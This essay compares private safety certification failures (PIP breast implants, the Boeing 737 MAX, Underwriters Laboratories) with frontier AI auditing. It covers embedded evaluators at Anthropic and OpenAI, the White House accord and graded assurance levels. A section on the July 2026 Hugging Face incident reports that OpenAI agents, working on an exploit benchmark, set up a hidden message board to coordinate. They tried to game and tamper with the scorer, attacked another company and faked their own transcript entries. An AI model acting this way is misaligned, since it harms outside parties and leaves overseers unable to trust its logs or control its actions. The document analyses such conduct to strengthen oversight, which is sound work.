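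True independence is harder to legislate. Under the bill, the developer would still hire its own verifier, much as listed companies hire their own auditors. Financial auditors at least answer to independent directors and face inspections that produce public reports. An AI bill that lets developers pay their own auditors could require both. Inspectors could check, as the PCAOB does, whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed, without having to decide whether the model was safe.

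## How delegated safety certification failed for PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Auditing an AI model is more like certifying a product that could injure people than like checking a company's accounts. Governments have delegated product certification for decades, sometimes with terrible results. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, kept approving breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) while PIP filled many of them with industrial silicone. The US government let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

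### How PIP kept its certificate

In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device only after a *notified body* has assessed it. Notified bodies are certifiers, mostly private companies, that a member state considers competent and has notified to the European Commission. The manufacturer hires and pays the notified body. If the device passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the system dates from the 1980s, when the EU began writing only essential requirements into law and left the technical details to standards bodies.

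PIP hired TÜV in 1997. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, review the design file and return periodically to check that the company still followed the approved system. It did not have to test finished implants. The design file named a medical silicone gel made by NuSil, an American company, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and approved PIP each time.

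French government inspectors discovered the fraud during a two-day inspection in March 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could only find out which one she had by having the implants removed.

TÜV Rheinland maintains that it could not have detected the fraud. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP systematically concealed all evidence of other raw materials, and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures. But the French judgments describe a large gap in the concealment. PIP bought none of the approved NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP's staff had deleted purchases of the industrial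 gel from the purchasing database but had not added fake purchases of NuSil.

TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have compared how much gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. They could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the industrial gel, because employees hid it only when they knew an audit was coming.

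Verbruggen and van Leeuwen give a different account, in which TÜV never audited PIP's business records and PIP falsified invoices to show the expected purchases of medical gel. The French court's account is probably more reliable on this point because it draws on the criminal investigation, including interviews with the auditors.

TÜV also argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick the NuSil orders out of many raw materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed and allow for old stock. That would be a good defense for missing a slight shortfall in gel purchases, but it is much weaker for missing a full year without any, especially since purchases had already dropped sharply in 2002.

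According to a second ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), employees of TÜV's French subsidiary conducted or joined all the certification and surveillance audits. They found repeated problems with sterilization and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP and even set the fee for the notified body, its German sister company. The case resembles the Gujarat audits, although the French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

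### One rule, opposite verdicts

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so women looked for someone else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body owes to patients, and the Court answered in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*.

The court held that the directive then in force imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body had to act with due diligence, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certification rules exist partly to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

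German patients got nothing from TÜV. One appeals court said that PIP's fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV to catch with the powers it had. A health insurer seeking €50,287 for operations on 26 women later won a partial victory in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). The judges found that TÜV's contract with PIP gave patients no rights, because PIP had signed it to get access to the market. But they ruled that a notified body could still be liable to patients for breaching its statutory duties, and sent the case back. No German PIP claim succeeded on this basis, and the last one failed in autumn 2023, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favor, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

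French courts, by contrast, mostly held TÜV liable, but the litigation took years. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that judgment, and the Cour de cassation revived the case in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In 2021, appeals courts in Paris and Aix-en-Provence both found TÜV liable. The Aix court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose documents did not prove they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

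In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault but overturned parts of both judgments because their reasoning about dates was contradictory. The Aix court had made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, a date before the fraud began. The Paris court had held TÜV liable only from September 2006, although it had found that the missing gel purchases were visible earlier. The appeals court in Lyon had to consider the remaining questions, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that thousands of individual assessments were still under way. Two more rulings in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable for failing to inspect without notice or when evidence warranted it, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*.

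Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women that ranged from €7,000 to more than €37,000 and averaged €16,555. If all 13,456 women accepted by the Aix court received that average, TÜV would owe about €223 million. The French courts also recognized anxiety as a harm and allowed claims from women outside the EU, because they too had trusted the CE mark.

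*Schmitt* may also discourage certifiers from examining records. The French case against TÜV was strong because TÜV's auditors had looked at the purchasing records and missed what was in them. A certifier that never opened those records would have had less evidence to act on, and so perhaps a better defense. A law for AI auditors could avoid this by listing records they must examine even when nothing looks wrong.

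### Stricter certifiers and longer queues

The European Commission began to tighten the system in 2013. It set stricter conditions for designating notified bodies and recommended that they make unannounced visits at least once every three years. It also recommended that auditors check whether the quantity of key raw materials matches the number of finished products, a comparison TÜV did not make.

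In *joint assessments*, experts from the Commission and other member states examine a certifier together with its national authority. Previously, each country decided on its own whether a certifier was competent, and a certifier approved by the most lenient country could serve manufacturers throughout the EU.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made the new system binding. It requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, less often than the Commission had recommended. During these audits, the auditors must test a sample of devices or check the production process. Generally, nobody may lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again.

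Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the scandal. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only 20 had been designated under it. There were 36 by late 2022 and about 50 by 2025. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Certification often took more than a year. Pediatric heart specialists warned that some devices for children could disappear from the market because too few were sold to justify the cost of certifying them.

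In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move to the new rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying those rules. Strict designation of certifiers explains only part of the backlog. The regulation also demanded more clinical evidence, the pandemic disrupted site visits, and Brexit removed British certifiers. Late certificates are also much easier to count than frauds that better inspections prevented. Still, the EU set stricter standards for certifiers while giving them more work, so a backlog was predictable.

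AI regulators would have less room for such a mistake. The EU could relieve the pressure by extending old certificates, but a new frontier model would have none. If too few auditors qualified, a government would have to delay the model's release or let the developer skip the audit. A government might do better to approve auditors first for tasks they can already do well, such as checking whether a developer followed its safety framework, and add adequacy assessments as more specialists qualify.

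### How Boeing certified its own airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long relied on people inside the industry. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has had authority to approve designs and test results for the FAA. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

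The 737 MAX case involved delegation to the manufacturer itself, with no third-party auditor. TÜV risked losing a client if it was too strict, while a strict engineer in Boeing's unit had to worry about their career. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor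 gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The inspector general found that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. At Boeing's request, the FAA let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

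In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud the following year. The House transportation committee found that members of the certification unit had also failed to tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test they knew of. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

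The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation itself. In 2020, the House committee condemned the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". An international panel of regulators reported in 2019 that Boeing had given separate FAA groups fragmented information about MCAS, which left the agency unable to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary found that the FAA had followed its process, and it recommended keeping delegation. These findings are compatible because the FAA could follow its process and still miss the danger. The process let Boeing enlarge a safety-critical function without a fresh review by everyone who needed to know.

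Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also bans interference with unit members and protects whistleblowers.

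In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganization of its certification unit had made retaliation harder, though still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the plane had left the factory without the bolts that held the panel in place. This manufacturing failure was unrelated to MCAS, but it suggests that new rules for certification staff did not fix problems elsewhere in the company. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some MAX planes again, in alternate weeks.

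An outside auditor would have been freer than Boeing's engineers to object to MCAS, but might have known even less about it. For AI, the closest parallel to the 2016 change is giving a model new tools or loosening its safeguards after the auditor has finished testing. An audit contract or law could require the developer to report such changes and could suspend the auditor's conclusion until someone has reviewed them.

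### Testers who worked for the insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with money from fire insurers, who had no reason to want lenient tests because they would have to pay if an approved product burned down a building. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago in 1893 to inspect wiring for insurers worried about fires at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with their backing. Insurers could also put pressure on manufacturers by charging more to cover buildings with untested equipment.

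The laboratory soon began inspecting factories as well as samples. UL's inspectors still arrive unannounced to check that products coming off the line match the design UL tested. TÜV would probably have found PIP's industrial gel if it had made visits like these.

By around 1916, fees from manufacturers covered the laboratory's costs, and manufacturers still pay UL. Its tests have stayed credible for the past century without depending on insurers' money, probably because fires were common. If UL approved a dangerous kind of switch, insurers would see the claims and could demand a stricter standard. Building inspectors and retailers also came to rely on its mark, so UL had more to lose from a bad reputation than from one unhappy client.

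One proposal for AI certification would use insurance to give auditors a similar incentive, but this would probably work only for harms that happen often enough to produce claims. An insurer can learn which auditors are too lenient from a thousand cases of bad advice or leaked data, but it can't wait for several biological attacks to learn the same thing.

### What product certifiers have that AI auditors lack

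Product certifiers usually examine a design that stays the same. A medical-device certificate can last five years, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. AI developers release new models every few months and change the instructions, filters and tools around them between releases. Certification that takes more than a year would often finish after customers had moved on to another model. AI auditors may have to approve the developer's process for making changes, as TÜV did with PIP's quality system. They would also have to check that the developer follows the process, and do so far more often than TÜV did.

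Engineers also know a lot about how these products fail. Laboratories can stretch implants until they rupture and heat insulation until it burns. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers estimate that probability from the known failure rates of parts. No one has comparable failure rates for an AI model. Such calculations can go badly wrong even in a mature field, as they did for the MAX, where the error was an assumption about how people would react. For an AI model, nearly every important number would depend on assumptions of that kind.

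After a plane crash, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and compare the accident with thousands of normal flights. Those investigating the first 737 MAX crash identified MCAS as a likely cause within weeks, although the FAA let the MAX keep flying until after the second. Harm from an AI model may leave no such evidence, particularly if someone runs a stolen copy on their own computers.

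Frontier AI developers share the conditions that let PIP and Boeing mislead their certifiers. They are under commercial pressure to release products quickly, hold most of the evidence, and usually know when the auditor is coming. An unannounced visit can stop employees from hiding evidence, but a model may still detect that it is being tested.

The comparison of gel with implants transfers better to AI, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Training and running a large model uses computing power, which leaves billing records, chip logs and electricity bills. An auditor could compare the total computing power used with the training runs, tests and customer use that the developer has declared. A large unexplained surplus might point to an undeclared model, and a test that used almost no computing power probably did not happen as described. The auditor should get some of these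 figures directly from the cloud provider or the electricity company, as TÜV could have done by calling NuSil.

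## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host *embedded evaluators* for weeks or months. These are outsiders who work in a developer's offices and use some of its internal systems. By contrast, TÜV's auditors visited PIP's factory eight times in ten years, always by appointment.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using it internally for some time, and a misaligned model could already have interfered with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also doesn't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo's main example is the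 July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it.

METR had already tried a limited version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

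### One team with broad access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides whether something belongs in one. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

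METR published its first results on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. This matters for safety because a company that builds each model faster has less time to find problems in the previous one.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of it therefore came before the October announcement. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

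METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. One published measure, based on benchmark scores, puts the speedup at 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

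Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But almost any detail about how a frontier model is made could help a rival, so this reason could justify nearly any redaction. METR says Anthropic can redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in the October terms.

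In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Unlike readers of TÜV's certificates, readers of this table at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models and gave METR a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

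The public and private versions of the risk report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this discrepancy, even with unlimited queries to the model.

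### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI described its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internal activity. Depending on the task, they can see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

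| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
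| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning, selected safety tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

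If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Sarbanes-Oxley gave audit committees a similar role, but this committee could be as passive as Enron's audit committee was.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging restriction. Embedding evaluators is supposed to reveal what happens before release, but under this rule Transluce cannot publish results about a model until OpenAI releases it. The Hugging Face attack involved both a released and an unreleased model. If METR had accepted the same rule when it investigated the attack, it could not have published its findings about the unreleased model.

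Apollo's restriction on interviews is easier to defend. An employee may speculate or misremember, and requiring formal confirmation prevents Apollo from reporting an offhand remark as fact. But the requirement also gives OpenAI some control over employees' testimony. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

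Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is a serious commitment of staff, but neither Apollo nor Transluce has the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but concludes that the pilots fall short of the September pledge.

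Four teams with different methods may notice things that one team would miss, but there is a risk that nobody outside OpenAI sees how the parts fit together, as happened at the FAA with MCAS. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting the teams share confidential findings with one another.

Outside evaluators have found problems when given deep access. In October, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had discovered several new vulnerabilities during a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

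Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, so OpenAI could end the access by not renewing them, although it and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. The comparison would hold only if evaluators had a legal right to stay, like the right of access to records that the FRONTIER Act would give them.

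### How METR investigated the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026) is the most detailed public example of what embedded evaluators can do. It reconstructs how hundreds of OpenAI's agents came to attack another company during a test.

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One agent then used the store to set up a message board.

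Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over about five days. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI had built no such check, so the flags would have been accepted.

The agents spent the following days trying to fool or tamper with a check that did not exist. They organized joint projects, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Some also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found small-scale fakery in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

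That last finding matters for every audit that depends on logs. An AI developer's staff can tamper with records, as Andersen's staff did by destroying documents and PIP's did by deleting purchases, but the model can also alter them without anyone at the company knowing.

### What six days could establish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the on-site work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI also supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier ones. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project rather than the name of an agent, and that mistake would have stayed in the report if the investigation had ended after two days.

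OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It estimates this could take weeks or months. The August report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI's training produced agents willing to do it.

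The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far more than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. METR itself says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits and unusually high usage limits. Since those credits pay for OpenAI's models, models closely related to the agents under investigation probably did some of the reading. They might have missed the same things that OpenAI's own monitoring missed, or judged the agents' behavior too leniently. There is no sign that this changed the findings, but a second analysis using another developer's model would be a worthwhile check if OpenAI allowed it.

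METR also negotiated with OpenAI over the text of its report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

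In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It worried that a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and says this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it faces pressure much like that on Gujarat's auditors, except that instead of a client, it could lose the access it needs to do this kind of work at all.

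### Conflicts of interest without a fee

Evaluators who take no payment from developers avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on developers in other ways. METR says AI companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A dispute with a developer could therefore disrupt work unrelated to auditing that developer.

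METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens. It reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times what CAISI receives in a year. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation come to less than 1% of those commitments. Paying for them would remove an easy criticism, but METR would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

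A donor who owns shares in an AI company, or wants a particular policy, could influence what an evaluator studies without commenting on any report. Evaluators could limit this risk by publicly naming their large donors and disclosing any stakes those donors hold in developers.

Social ties are harder to disclose or avoid. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic, because they would treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

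This is a strong objection to describing METR as independent, but it would be hard to turn into a rule because specialists are scarce and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked, studied or lived with one another. A workable rule would apply to individuals. For example, an evaluator could bar a former OpenAI employee from examining OpenAI for a few years but still let them examine Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

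Commercial ties are easier to regulate. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Accenture has a different conflict at Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude models to Accenture's clients, which gives Accenture a stake in the reputation of the product it evaluates.

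Apollo faces a milder version of the problem of reviewing its own work. It previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. The earlier work gives Apollo useful experience but may also make it slower to question methods it helped test.

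The best-known dispute about an AI evaluator's funding concerned a benchmark rather than an audit. The research group Epoch AI used money from OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems to check the results. It admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to disclose the arrangement earlier.

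The secrecy caused the damage, because outsiders learned about the relationship only after seeing a score that depended on it. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused the problems. Evaluators now tend to describe their terms in advance. Transluce published its conditions before the pilot began and will document them again in its final report, using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of each assessment. These safeguards let readers discount a compromised report, but they don't give evaluators more power to resist pressure.

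Developers also have reasons for caution. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target, which is a fair argument for making evaluators work on the developers' equipment.

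### The White House accord and its December deadline

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators." Including evaluators makes the pledge much easier to keep, because an evaluator may only run tests.

That description doesn't define independence, set a minimum scope or give a date by which anyone must finish an audit. Each company has filled the gaps for itself. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Developers are now deciding how strictly to apply the last condition to their own evaluators. A strict reading could exclude almost everyone, because evaluators of frontier models can't operate without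 access from developers, while a loose reading would allow free tokens and shared offices.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the accord's six signatories, have named their outside evaluators. Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI says its four pilots fulfill its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

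A deadline for hiring evaluators is also much weaker than one for results. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will end in mid-January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March. OpenAI can therefore meet the December deadline before either has finished its assessment. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a short deadline may also encourage companies to agree to small projects quickly instead of negotiating better access.

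Anthropic has given itself until December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Those are the right subjects, but Anthropic, as a developer, has an interest in how strict the rules are. The best test of the proposal will be whether it would let an evaluator stay after Anthropic wanted it to leave.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers do not usually make precise, standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would still like outside groups to take on these roles, but thinks the evidence needs to be public so that researchers can develop standards. This makes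 Anthropic's redactions more harmful than they first appear, since they keep evidence from other researchers as well as from the public.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Its pilot at OpenAI will test four, including the claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use." A single clear transcript of an attempt could refute that claim, but to confirm it, Apollo would need to know that OpenAI's records were complete and that no model had altered them. The July attack gives Apollo reason to doubt both.

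## The proposal for graded AI assurance levels

When Apollo reports on OpenAI's claims, readers will need to know how much of the evidence Apollo checked itself and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that every audit carry a label with that information. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing, in which the auditor largely trusts the company, to permanent monitoring that should remain reliable even if the company tries to cheat.

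The paper came out in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. It has 48 authors, most of whom don't necessarily endorse all of it. Several work for organizations that could gain business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions.

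### Why the audits would cover whole companies

The proposal rests on eight principles:

1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
2. Auditors examine the whole company as well as individual models.
3. Each audit states its level of assurance.
4. Auditors get deep access to confidential information, under strict security.
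5. A conclusion lapses when the facts behind it change.
6. Auditors are independent and have the necessary expertise.
7. Auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods.
8. The board gets the full report, and the public gets at least a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

The second principle addresses what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a false impression of the whole. An auditor might test the best-known model while staff use a riskier one, or approve a system shortly before the company loosens a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm when software links many of its actions together. A company could also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights exposed.

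OpenAI's July incident supports this argument, because an auditor who tested one agent at a time would probably have missed the agents' shared message board.

Auditors would therefore look at a company's computing hardware and decision-making along with its models. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may be hiding a model or may not know what its teams are doing.

### The four levels

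The cost estimates below are very rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | Scope and access | What the auditor still trusts | Confidence claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system: queries to several versions, written reasoning, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | The auditor found no glaring problems |
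| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems and wider company practices: partial access to model internals, sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Direct evidence supports the conclusion in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The whole company: all weights, any system or decision, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is highly likely to be true |
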